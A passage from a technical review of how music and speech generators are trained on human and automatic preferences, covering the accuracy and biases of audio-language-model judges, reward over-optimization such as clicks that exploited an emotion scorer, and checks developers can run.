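*MR-FlowDPO* reports that training a music generator with DPO on 32,000 human-labelled pairs brought no improvement over training it on 32,000 pairs chosen by automatic scores. Both sets came from the same pool of clips. In the automatic pairs, the winner had to beat the loser on production quality, match to the prompt and a measure of musical consistency.

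| Generator | Production quality | Enjoyment | CLAP score | FAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.58 | 6.90 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 32,000 human pairs | 7.80 | 7.21 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 32,000 automatic pairs | 7.90 | 7.11 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90,000 automatic pairs | 8.08 | 7.31 | 0.38 | 1.23 |

All four measures are automatic, and the researchers also used two of them, production quality and the CLAP score, to choose the automatic pairs. The comparison therefore favours the generator trained on those pairs. Even so, with equal numbers of pairs, the automatic pairs were only slightly ahead on production quality and level on the CLAP score. The human pairs did slightly better on enjoyment and FAD, which were not used to choose the pairs. The enjoyment score, however, comes from the same family of predictors as production quality.

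No one asked listeners to compare the generator trained on human pairs with the one trained on automatic pairs. In a separate listening test, people preferred the generator trained on automatic pairs to the original by a net margin of about 25 percentage points, so automatic pairs can produce an audible improvement. At MusicPrefs's rate of 40 cents per comparison, 32,000 human labels would cost about $12,800. Having the same listeners compare the two trained generators a few hundred times would cost a small fraction of that, and would show whether the larger expense had been worthwhile.

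## Audio-language models as judges of speech and music

A developer who cannot afford human listeners could use an audio-language model, such as Google's Gemini, instead. These models accept two clips and a written question, so they can compare clips without preference training. The developer can change the criterion by rewriting the question, and the model will also output an explanation of its choice. Ma and colleagues used one this way to produce the pseudo-labels for CMI-RM.

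In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best general models matched listeners on about 70–80% of speech pairs with a clear winner, and on a smaller share when the clips were close in quality. For music, the best open model was right about 60% of the time when comparing clips from a single generator, which is about as good as one expert.

### 99,000 pairs of synthetic speech

For *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hired 69 annotators in China to compare 99,000 pairs of clips from six speech synthesizers. Two annotators decided which clip in each pair sounded more natural or called a tie, and a third judged the pair if they disagreed. The work took two months and had a market value of about $70,000, or 28 cents a judgement. All the annotators agreed on only 51% of pairs. On another 12%, three annotators gave three different answers.

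From this collection the researchers drew 1,000 test pairs and measured how often various methods picked the annotators' favourite.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FAD | 48.6% |
| UTMOS, a MOS predictor | 53.7% |
| DNSMOS, a MOS predictor | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 67.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 69.1% |
| Bradley–Terry model trained on the human data | 72.7% |
| Reasoning judge trained on the human data | 77.2% |

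FAD's result is unsurprising, since it was designed to compare sets of clips. UTMOS was barely better than guessing, which matters more because developers use it to compare modern synthesizers.

Both trained judges started from Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that scored 60.6% without the training. Unlike the Bradley–Terry version, the reasoning judge writes an analysis of both clips before scoring them. To train it, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash write analyses of 42,000 pairs. They first trained Qwen2.5-Omni to imitate the 25,000 analyses that agreed with the annotators' verdict. They then used reinforcement learning on the other 17,000 pairs, with a reward of 1 for picking the annotators' favourite and −1 for any other answer. A majority vote over ten of the judge's answers raised its accuracy to 79.4%.

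### Testing on the easy half

All 1,000 test pairs come from the 51% of pairs on which annotators fully agreed, and none are ties. This gives the test reliable labels but removes the pairs whose differences are hardest to hear. A developer who wants a model to label new clips cannot remove the hard pairs this way, because nobody has rated those clips yet.

When Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote an analysis first, it matched the annotators on 70.5% of the test pairs. It matched them on only about 60% of the 42,000 training pairs, which include split votes. Some of that drop comes from the labels, since a two-to-one vote could easily have gone the other way. But a developer who used Gemini to label the training pairs would still have gotten labels that matched the annotators' only about 60% of the time.

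The selection also makes it hard to compare the judges with people. The reasoning judge's 77.2% was measured only on pairs where the annotators all agreed. Two randomly chosen annotators agreed on 69.0% of pairs once ties were removed, but that figure includes disputed pairs, so the judge's higher score doesn't show that it outperforms people.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the judges on 500 recordings by two English voice actors, each paired with a commercial system's clone of the same voice. Gemini-2.5-Flash picked the human recording 50.8% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model 50.4% and the reasoning judge 62.4%. The test counts the human recording as correct without asking listeners, the same assumption that caused trouble in MUSHRA. Gemini's score near 50% could mean that it missed audible faults or that the clones were as natural as the originals.

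### When two ratings are close

Test pairs can be made more cheaply from existing ratings. In *From Scores to Preferences*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned six collections of MOS ratings into preference pairs, as Shi, Ai and Ling had done. They paired clips only within a collection, which avoids comparing ratings from different tests. They released the benchmark in 2025 as MOS-RMBench and later renamed it MOS-Pref.

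On its 9,240 test pairs, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 69.3% and Qwen3-Omni 69.1%. UTMOS scored 86.7% on the collection it was trained on, but between 61% and 73% on the other five. The best model, a Bradley–Terry scorer built on Qwen2-Audio and trained on 55,000 pairs, reached 80.0%. Qwen2-Audio itself scored 44.9% when the researchers simply asked it to choose. Reasoning judges reached about 78%, so they did not have the advantage here that they had in SpeechJudge.

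All the models did poorly when the two ratings were close. Even the best one was wrong on at least 40% of the closest pairs, and reasoning judges scored only 54–56% when the ratings differed by less than 0.2 points.

The models' errors on close pairs may come as much from noisy labels as from the models themselves. Suppose each clip's score is the average of eight ratings with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two such averages then has a standard error of 0.5. If one clip is ahead by 0.1, it has only about a 58% chance of really being better, so even a perfect judge would appear to fail. Four people who checked 100 pairs of all kinds agreed with the labels 82% of the time. To show whether the models can detect small differences, the test would need more ratings per clip.

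Cao and colleagues tried to improve their reasoning judges with a reward that depends on the gap between a pair's two ratings. When the ratings are nearly equal, a right answer earns about 2 and a wrong one −1. When the gap is wide, the rewards are 1 and −2, so the difference is 3 in both cases. The standard form of GRPO, the training algorithm, uses only each answer's reward relative to those of other answers to the same pair, so shifting both rewards equally has no effect on training. The reported gain of about one percentage point is therefore probably chance variation between training runs.

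### Results for models from 2026

Newer models have improved less on this task than a direct comparison of scores suggests. In *REAL*, Song, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-3.1-Pro on the 400 Chinese pairs in SpeechJudge's test set, and it scored 79.8%. The older Gemini-2.5-Flash had also scored about 80% on the Chinese pairs, but English and mixed-language pairs lowered its total to 69.1%. Most of the annotators were native Mandarin speakers, and they agreed with one another on 74% of ordinary Chinese pairs and 62% of English ones, so the English labels are also less reliable.

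Song and colleagues built a harder test using clips from four strong recent synthesizers. Ten annotators compared each pair, and the researchers kept the 207 pairs in which at least seven chose the same clip, so an average annotator would match the labels at least 70% of the time. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 67.3% and Qwen3.5-Omni 67.6%. SpeechJudge's trained judge, which had scored 83.0% on the Chinese pairs, scored 58.5% on this test.

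Some models choose between clips by their position rather than their quality. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) played 60 pairs of clips in both orders. The clips in each pair differed by at least one MOS point, a gap most listeners would notice. Gemini-3-Flash picked the same position both times in 42% of pairs, GPT-Audio in 76%, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni in all of them. A judge that answered at random would pick the same position twice in half the pairs. Gemini-3-Flash was right 69% of the time and the other two about half the time. Sending the clips as separate files instead of one joined recording reduced GPT-Audio's same-position rate to 42%, but its accuracy was still no better than guessing.

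Even when a model has been trained as a judge, its accuracy can depend on the order of the clips. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) compares clips on particular aspects of delivery, which SpeechJudge's judge was not trained to separate. On this benchmark, that judge's accuracy differed by 29.4 percentage points depending on whether the right clip came first or second.

Text in the prompt can also override the sound. Park and colleagues gave six models recordings of emotional voices, each with a deliberately wrong classifier label for the emotion. Five of the six named the right emotion no more than 10% of the time. When the wrong label was for the language spoken, four of the six still answered almost perfectly. Those four could identify the language from the recording alone, whereas most of the models were poor at recognising emotions even without a misleading label.

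Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, looked for features of the sound that sway judges. They made one copy of a clip 6 decibels louder and changed nothing else. Five judges, including Gemini-3.1-Pro, preferred the louder copy 58% of the time on average. People preferred it 61% of the time, so a judge that learned from them would probably learn the same preference. Loudness is therefore an easy target for over-optimization, since a generator could raise its score by turning up the volume.

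Other preferences were stronger in the models than in people. Given two sentences with the same meaning, the judges chose the more elaborate one 71% of the time and listeners 55%. Adding silence to the shorter sentence or repeating it did not make the judges choose it, so they were not simply rewarding length. The judges also preferred a happy delivery to a neutral one 53% of the time, against 41% for listeners. The human figures are rough because they come from 15 people and 60 pairs. The judges' written explanations rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict, so reading them would not have revealed these preferences.

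A model may also use rating scales and ties differently from people. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), one Gemini model ranked conversations about as well as the other models tested, but its average score for audio clarity was 1.5 points below the human average. Mixing its scores with human ratings would make the clips it judged look worse. *SpeechCritic* (2026) found that Gemini declared far fewer ties than a human panel, so it can pick a winner where people hear no difference.

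### Four probes for music judges

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, ran the most thorough check of music judges so far. They had five open models rate all 2,748 MusicEval clips from 1 to 5 and compared the results with the experts' ratings. Each model received the text prompt and the clip. Its score was the average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability it assigned to each.

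The researchers then changed one part of the procedure at a time. The table shows results for musical quality.

| Judge | Correlation with experts | Without audio | Effect of clip played | Effect of clip replaced | Same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 69% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 78% |
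| Music Flamingo | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 99% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 25% |

**Removing the audio.** A judge could agree with experts without listening if some prompts tend to produce better music. To measure this effect, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski predicted each clip's rating from the ratings of other generators' clips for the same prompt, which gave a correlation of 0.08. Without audio, no judge exceeded that. For match to the prompt, the same method gave 0.19, and the judges reached at most 0.07 without audio. The judges' agreement with experts, although low, therefore came mainly from the sound.

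In one test, the researchers kept the prompt but played the judge a different generator's clip. They then measured how strongly the judge's score depended on the experts' ratings of the new clip and of the original, which was not played. The original can have some effect because both clips share a prompt, but the new clip should matter more. It did for all five judges when they scored match to the prompt, but when they scored quality, the difference was statistically clear only for Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni.

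Even Qwen3-Omni seems to rate mostly prompt match when told to rate quality. Its quality scores followed the experts' ratings of prompt match (0.37) far more closely than their ratings of quality (0.07). A developer who trained a generator on those scores would mostly reward it for matching the prompt.

The five judges compared 600 pairs of clips in both orders. If a judge relies on position only when two clips are close in quality, it should show less position bias when experts rated the clips far apart. Qwen3-Omni fitted this pattern, choosing the same position in both orders for 30% of the pairs with the closest expert ratings and 19% of those with the widest gap. The other four judges' bias did not change with the gap.

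Music Flamingo chose the second clip 99% of the time, but its probabilities, averaged over both clip orders, favoured the experts' choice in 66% of pairs, almost the same as Qwen3-Omni's 67%. A developer who recorded only the model's answers would have lost nearly all of this information about the experts' preferences.

Across three wordings of the instruction, Qwen3-Omni's correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.31 and Music Flamingo's from 0.00 to 0.25. Both did worst when told to "act as an expert music critic". Under the original wording, the correlations of all five judges ranged from 0.11 to 0.31, so the wording mattered about as much as the choice of model. When Qwen3-Omni rated how well the music matched its prompt, rewording the instruction barely changed its correlation, which stayed at 0.34 or 0.35.

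The results also depended on the test set. On SongEval's songs, the judges' correlations with experts ranged from 0.27 to 0.67. Qwen2.5-Omni was the weakest judge of quality on MusicEval but the second best on SongEval, behind Qwen3-Omni. The study covers only open models that run on one workstation, so it doesn't show how Gemini would perform.

### Ranking generators and choosing clips

A correlation of 0.31 is hard to interpret without knowing how closely human raters agree. Across all MusicEval clips, one expert's ratings correlate at 0.61 with the average of the other experts' ratings. The correlation is 0.25 among clips from a single generator and 0.98 when each generator's scores are averaged. By the formula used for MusicRL, these correlations correspond to picking the better of two items about 72%, 58% and 94% of the time.

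The same expert can be nearly perfect at one task and poor at another because averaging reduces random error. Suppose two generators differ in quality by 0.3 points, and a judge's score for any clip is typically off by one point. The judge would pick the better generator 58% of the time by comparing one clip from each, and 98% of the time by comparing averages over 100 clips from each. Clips from one generator also differ less in quality than clips from 31 generators, so they are harder to tell apart.

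In the extreme case, a judge could identify which generator made each clip and give every clip from the same generator the same score. This judge could rank generators perfectly and still be useless for best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, which compare clips from one generator.

A music judge that compares generators well may be poor at comparing outputs from the same generator. Music Flamingo's correlation with experts was 0.55 between generators but 0.18 within a single generator, while Qwen3-Omni's correlations were 0.36 and 0.30. The between-generator correlations are uncertain because there were only 31 generators, but choosing a judge by them would have favoured Music Flamingo, the worse of the two for training.

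Qwen3-Omni's 0.30 is slightly above the single expert's 0.25, so it was roughly as good as one musician on this task. A developer can hire four more musicians and average out their errors, but running Qwen3-Omni again gives identical scores, and its bias toward prompt match would remain however many labels it produced.

The same gap between ranking systems and judging individual pairs appears in speech. The judge built by Song and colleagues correctly ranked the four synthesizers in their harder test, and its predicted win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the real ones, but it was right about only about 65% of individual pairs. The system-level results also cover only four synthesizers, and the predicted win rates for the best and worst were each off by more than 13 percentage points.

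Zhang and colleagues had the reasoning judge pick the best of 100 versions of each sentence, all generated with one synthesizer, and asked people to compare its pick with a random version. People preferred the judge's pick 43% of the time and the random version 30%, with the rest tied, so the judge's pick won 59% of the comparisons that weren't ties. If the judge had been right about 77% of pairs from this synthesizer, as it was on the test set, its pick should have won about 94% of the time. A judge with about 54% accuracy would achieve the observed 59%. These estimates are approximate because they assume normal distributions, but that assumption can't explain such a large shortfall.

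### Checks before labelling data

Most of these checks need only a few hundred human comparisons and some computing time:

1. Ask listeners to compare clips from the generator that the labels will train, and keep the close pairs and ties. With 300 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points.
2. Remove the audio, then exchange the clip for another with the same prompt. Agreement with listeners should disappear in the first case, and the score should follow the new clip in the second.
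3. Present every pair in both orders and average the probabilities. Include some pairs of identical clips, for which a fair judge would favour neither position.
4. Match the loudness of all clips. Then make one copy 6 decibels louder and see whether the verdict changes.
5. Keep generator names, metric scores and classifier labels out of the prompt.
6. Try several wordings, choose one using half of the human comparisons, and measure its accuracy on the other half.
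7. Train a small Bradley–Terry model on the available human data and test it on the same held-out pairs. If it matches listeners better than the general model does, use it instead.

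## Training music and speech generators on learned scores

Training a music generator to raise an automatic score can make its music more enjoyable. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) trained a piano model for fifty minutes to raise its "content enjoyment" rating from Audiobox Aesthetics, Meta's scorer. Fourteen listeners then rated its music 1.22 points higher out of 10. Longer training raised the automatic rating further but made the pieces more alike. Developers have trained other music and speech generators on learned scores, but listeners have checked only some of the reported gains.

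### What Audiobox Aesthetics learned

Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, collected ratings for 97,000 clips of speech, music and other sounds, about 500 hours in all. Three raters scored each clip from 1 to 10 for production quality, production complexity, content enjoyment, and usefulness for making content. They then trained a neural network to predict each score from the sound alone.

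The network scores ten-second windows and averages the results, so the final score can't reflect whether a melody returns or a song builds towards its chorus. It also converts every clip to mono at 16,000 samples per second, which removes the stereo image and everything above 8 kHz, although raters had been instructed to consider stereo placement and high frequencies. None of the training clips came from a generator. The enjoyment predictions correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.75 on real music and 0.66 on a set that was four-fifths generated.

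It is not clear who the 158 raters were. Tjandra and colleagues say the raters represented the general public's opinions, while *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025), a report on a contest that used some of Meta's data, says they had "audio-related backgrounds". Jonason and colleagues complain that Meta did not disclose the raters' musical training, their culture or the music they heard. To qualify, raters had to agree closely with experts about production quality and complexity. Meta did not screen them on enjoyment, which is sensible because enjoyment is a matter of taste.

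*From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the scorer predicted listeners' choices in MusicPrefs. Excluding ties, listeners judged the clip with the higher enjoyment score more musical 60.4% of the time and better in fidelity 57.2% of the time. Of the four scores, usefulness best predicted which clip listeners found more musical, at 62.3%. The enjoyment score is about as accurate as MusicRL's preference model, although the two were tested against different listeners' judgments.

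The same study found that the scorer rates some generated music above real music. Clips from the generator JASCO averaged 7.33 for enjoyment, compared with 6.21 for the real recordings in MusicCaps. MusicCaps contains many poor recordings, but leaving out those tagged "low quality" raised its average only to 6.25.

### Tuning the piano model

The SMART generator writes MIDI, a list of notes with their timing and loudness, which other software turns into sound. At each training step, it wrote 64 pieces. The software played them on the same sampled piano, Audiobox Aesthetics scored ten seconds of each, and GRPO made the higher-scoring pieces more probable. A KL penalty kept the model near its starting point. Training took 200 steps and 50 minutes on one graphics card. The scorer supplied 12,800 ratings in that time, far more than a human panel could have given.

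The tuned model wrote more notes and fewer pauses, used a wider range of pitches, and varied the loudness more. The researchers recruited the 14 listeners from a computer science department. Each heard 30 unlabelled excerpts, half from each version of the model, and answered the exact question Meta had asked its raters: "How much do you enjoy this audio?" The 1.22-point gain is statistically significant (p = 0.002). The excerpts were also about ten seconds long, so the test closely matched what the scorer had learned to predict, but it doesn't show whether people would enjoy longer pieces from the tuned model more.

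A scorer that judges 60% of pairs correctly was probably good enough here because the original model had obvious faults. Some of its outputs contained few notes, and a few were silent, though the researchers excluded the silent ones from the comparison. Audiobox Aesthetics gives silence an enjoyment score of 3.24 and 11 real piano performances scores between 5.96 and 7.60. The scorer can therefore steer a generator away from long gaps even if it is poor at choosing between two competent pieces.

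The tuned model's output often scored higher than the real performances, which included Vladimir Ashkenazy playing Chopin and Keith Jarrett playing jazz. Jonason and colleagues rightly treat this as a limitation of the scorer, not evidence that the model plays better than the pianists.

### The same notes on another piano

The researchers also played ten existing pieces on five sampled pianos. The average enjoyment score ranged from 5.35 to 6.60 across the pianos, although the notes were identical. That 1.25-point difference is about three-quarters of the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 11 real performances.

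SMART used the same piano sound throughout training, so the model could raise its score only by changing the notes. A generator that produces sound directly could also gain a point by switching to a more popular piano tone, which listeners might like, without composing any better.

TuneJury's scores also depend on which instrument sounds are used. Kim and colleagues played 300 MIDI tracks with two sets of sampled instruments and found a rank correlation of only 0.69 between the resulting scores. Only a third of the tracks in the top tenth with one set of instruments stayed there with the other.

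To see what over-optimization would do, Jonason and colleagues trained the piano model for 1,000 steps instead of 200, and then for 1,000 steps without the KL penalty. The enjoyment score rose each time. But the average of 1,000 outputs showed distinct patterns, because the model kept placing similar notes at similar times.

The scorer could not penalize this because it rates each clip separately, so a model that generated one excellent piece over and over would get an excellent average. A listening test with single excerpts might miss the problem too. The 14 listeners heard only the 200-step model, so it isn't known whether the longer runs also made individual pieces worse.

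### Three ways to raise a TuneJury score

Kim and colleagues used TuneJury, their reward model trained on human comparisons, to optimize music generators in three ways. They measured the results only with automatic scores.

The first method was best-of-N selection with up to 32 candidates for each of 100 prompts. For the large MusicGen model, the average top score rose from 0.39 with one candidate to 1.37 with 32. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap predicts that listeners would choose the selected clip over an ordinary one about 73% of the time. The top score tends to rise with more candidates in any best-of-N selection, so the rise alone is not evidence that the clips improved.

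Results on other measures were mixed. The CLAP score for matching the prompt was higher after training for all four generators tested, but TuneJury takes CLAP embeddings as input, so this is not an independent check. For the large MusicGen, FAD with CLAP embeddings hardly changed, while FAD with MERT embeddings worsened from 3.91 to 4.74. The closest evidence from listeners comes from the test of CMI-RM, where the best of ten beat the best of three for one generator but not for another.

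The second method, DITTO, suits diffusion-type generators. It adjusts the random noise that generation starts from, without changing the generator's weights. The adjustments follow the gradient of the TuneJury score, backpropagated through the whole generation process. Kim and colleagues made five adjustments for each clip.

The third method, expert iteration, changes the generator's weights. FluxAudio-S, a small generator, produced nine clips for each of 100 prompts. The researchers kept the 90 clips with the highest scores and fine-tuned the generator only on those. They repeated the experiment at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights.

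| Generator | Version | TuneJury score | MAD (lower is closer to real music) | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | Original | −0.98 | 4.26 | 0.150 |
| TangoFlux | Adjusted noise | 0.58 | 2.05 | 0.193 |
| Stable Audio Open (small) | Original | 0.16 | 1.07 | 0.196 |
| Stable Audio Open (small) | Adjusted noise | 0.40 | 1.57 | 0.189 |
| FluxAudio-S | Original | −0.26 | 1.76 | 0.092 |
| FluxAudio-S | Fine-tuned, low rate | −0.10 | 2.05 | 0.111 |
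| FluxAudio-S | Fine-tuned, middle rate | 0.11 | 2.04 | 0.120 |
| FluxAudio-S | Fine-tuned, high rate | 0.15 | 2.43 | 0.116 |

Adjusting the noise improved TangoFlux on all three measures, but it made Stable Audio Open's output less like real music and slightly less close to its prompts. Kim and colleagues point out that TangoFlux started with a much lower score. Like the piano model, it probably had large faults to remove. The Stable Audio Open result is less certain because it comes from only 30 prompts, and the TuneJury score rose on 19 of them.

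Fine-tuning raised FluxAudio-S's score at every learning rate, but it also moved the model's output further from real music. The middle rate looks like the best compromise, with more than twice the score gain of the low rate at about the same distance. When the researchers repeated the whole cycle at the low rate, the score fell to −0.22 after the second round and −0.43 after the third, lower than before any training.

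Kim and colleagues explain that each round selects from an already narrower generator. The small training set may also contribute, since training for 5,000 steps with 16 clips at a time repeats the same 90 clips nearly 900 times. The researchers tested the generator on its training prompts, so even the gains from a single round may not carry over to new prompts.

This trade-off does not establish that TuneJury measures a real preference. They argue that it does because random noise would not produce it, but scores from a model that simply favoured loud drums could also be easy to raise while the music drifted away from real recordings. Such drift is not necessarily bad either, because MAD only partly matches listeners' judgements. TuneJury's scores imply that people should prefer the adjusted TangoFlux clips about 83% of the time, and a few hundred blind comparisons would show whether they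 do.

### Accurate words in a flat voice

Developers often train speech generators on a speech recognizer's error rate, because it is free and errors are easy to define. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can flatten prosody, the rhythm and intonation of speech. The researchers built a Korean synthesizer for a call centre and trained it with GRPO on 1.6 million text prompts, using a reward that combined the recognizer's character errors with a measure of likelihood. Errors fell, but the range of pitch narrowed until the voice was nearly monotone.

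Rewarding the synthesizer for resembling the target speaker raised its error rate to 43% and often made it fail to stop at the end of a sentence.

The researchers then tried DPO with human choices. In each round, the current synthesizer produced pairs of clips, people chose the more natural clip in 200 pairs, and the synthesizer trained on those choices. The next round started from the new version and used new pairs, so three rounds took 600 comparisons.

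To evaluate the results, 27 people cast 596 blind votes on nine systems, including three commercial ones. Shin and colleagues turned the votes into Elo ratings, which come from chess and work like Bradley–Terry scores. A system rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

| Version | Character errors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.9% | 1150 |
| GRPO on transcription | 2.2% | 754 |
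| GRPO with speaker similarity added | 42.6% | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.8% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.6% | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.3% | 1064 |

GRPO clearly made the output worse for listeners. Based on their ratings, they would choose the original over the more accurate GRPO version 91% of the time. They even preferred the version that often failed to stop over the GRPO version.

The benefit of DPO is much less certain. Shin and colleagues write that it "restores" natural prosody, but the first round started from the original synthesizer, not the flattened one, so it avoided the collapse rather than repairing it. Only the second round beat the original, and its 40-point lead means it would win about 56% of the time. With some 130 votes per system, the standard error of a difference between two ratings is also about 40 points. The third round did worse than the second, so more rounds are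 not always better, and a developer needs listeners to decide which version to keep.

### Clicks that sounded like emotion

*Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025), a review, warns that rewarding emotion directly, an obvious remedy for a flat voice, might produce exaggerated, unnatural speech if the generator is trained only on an emotion classifier. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used DiffRO, which, like ReFL, adjusts a generator along the gradient of a reward model, in this case one that recognized emotions. They found that the generator learned to add mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants, which the reward model scored as stronger emotion.

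Their solution, Robust Reward Policy Optimization (RRPO), keeps the training method but makes the reward model harder to fool. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 recordings of one Mandarin speaker, each with a human label for one of five emotions, and made three changes to the training:

- **Label smoothing** lowers the target for the labelled emotion to slightly below certainty, as CMI-RM's training did for the labelled winner.
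- **Mixup** overlays part of one recording on another and mixes their two labels according to the length and energy of the added part. The score should then change gradually as the sound changes, without a sharp boundary for the generator to cross.
- **Adversarial training** finds the small change to a recording's embedding that would most increase the reward model's error, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway.

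Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated 50 sentences from each system on a five-point scale.

| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2, the original generator | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on the emotional recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

RRPO had the highest average rating on both questions. Its lead over DiffRO is clearer for naturalness than for emotion, where the difference of 0.13 could be due to chance. DiffRO's naturalness rating is only 0.04 below the original generator's, well within the margin of error, so the ratings alone don't show that DiffRO made speech less natural. The evidence for the clicks comes mainly from the researchers' own listening.

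Wang and colleagues also tested the reward model's accuracy at recognizing emotions in recordings it had not trained on. The full method raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on one Mandarin set, from 51% to 55% on another, and from 66% to 68% in English. Most of the improvement came from mixup, while adversarial training slightly lowered two of the three results. The researchers take the gains as evidence that the model is hard to exploit. But a model can recognize emotion in ordinary recordings and still misjudge clicks that no human speaker would make. The listening test is better evidence, but it compares only the complete method with DiffRO, so it doesn't show which of the three changes mattered.

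### Four measures that must agree

One scorer may penalize a click that another misses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*, used this idea to train systems that repair damaged recordings. They had a system produce several repairs of the same recording and scored each in four ways. NISQA, a MOS predictor, measured overall quality, and DNSMOS measured noise and distortion. The other two measures checked that the words and the speaker's voice had not changed. They counted one repair as better than another only if it did better on all four measures.

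This rule discards many pairs. If the four measures were unrelated, they would all agree on only one pair in eight. Discarded pairs can be replaced by generating more candidates, which requires no listeners. The resulting dataset, GenSR-Pref, has about 80,000 pairs and no new human labels, although NISQA and DNSMOS were trained on human ratings.

The researchers applied DPO to three repair systems that work in different ways. Listeners then compared each system before and after training:

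| System | Prefer trained version | No preference | Prefer original |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyEnhance | 45.5% | 45.5% | 9.1% |
| AR+Soundstorm | 54.5% | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| Flow-SR | 36.4% | 42.4% | 21.2% |

All three results favour training, but every percentage is a multiple of 1/33, which suggests as few as 33 judgements per system. If so, only the AnyEnhance result is clearly beyond chance.

The evidence for using four measures instead of one comes from automatic scores. When AR+Soundstorm was trained on pairs chosen using NISQA alone, its NISQA score rose from 4.56 to 4.81, while its scores for preserving the words and for signal quality fell slightly. With all four measures, NISQA reached 4.85 and the other scores rose as well. The harm from using one measure was therefore small, and much less severe than the collapse of the PESQ-trained enhancer. The comparison also relies on the same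 measures used to choose the pairs, so it would not reveal a fault that none of them captures.

Tuning on a single source of feedback can also produce speech that listeners prefer. In *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback* (2025), 20 listeners compared 30 sentences and strongly preferred a speech enhancer tuned with DPO.

Zhang and colleagues also found that AnyEnhance collapsed when they used the clean original as the winner in every pair, even though no repair could be better than the original. The original is so easy to distinguish from the system's own outputs that the system could keep lowering the DPO loss by making all those outputs less probable, without learning which repairs are better.

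Each system also improved most when trained on pairs of its own outputs. Flow-SR's NISQA score rose from 4.18 to 4.65 with its own pairs, but only to 4.27 with AnyEnhance's. Pairs from Flow-SR lowered AnyEnhance's overall DNSMOS score. A developer with a small budget for human comparisons should therefore spend it on outputs from the generator being trained, since existing comparisons of other systems' outputs may not transfer.

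### How far a small dataset can take a generator

Researchers studied over-optimization systematically in text before audio developers ran into it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized a text generator against them. Because the gold model could score any output cheaply, they could measure true reward, defined as the gold model's score, at every stage.

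For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

R = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, and a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, when the KL divergence is about 7, and the whole gain has disappeared by a divergence of 55. The smaller model's score does not indicate when the gold score will peak.

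DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 judging the outputs.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. They proved an upper limit for a simplified case in which true quality follows a bell curve:

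gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the spread of quality among the original outputs, and p is the chance that an output is relevant to a given prompt. The smaller term inside the braces sets the limit. With few comparisons, allowing more divergence brings no further improvement and risks over-optimization.

The logarithm is encouraging for developers with little data. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 25%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a large gold model, the best achievable gold score followed this pattern closely. The fit was only slightly looser when random noise had reversed a third of the labels.

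Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL divergence of roughly log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of outputs relevant to a given prompt. For 200 comparisons, that is at most 5.3, when every output is relevant to every prompt, and 2.3 when only one in 20 is. Choosing the best of 32 clips already produces a divergence of 2.5. These figures are only a rough guide for audio, because the experiments used text and an AI judge. The theory also assumes that the labels reflect true quality apart from random noise, so it does not cover a bias that all the listeners share, like the one in MUSHRA tests of synthetic voices.

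### Comparing the defences

Some of the defences in these studies limit how far training moves the generator, while others try to improve the labels or the reward model.

| Defence | How it works | New human labels | Evidence from listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Keeps the generator close to the original | None | Listeners preferred the SMART model, which used one |
| Early stopping | Ends training before quality falls | A listening check on each candidate version | Raters preferred the MusicRL versions that researchers had picked partly by ear |
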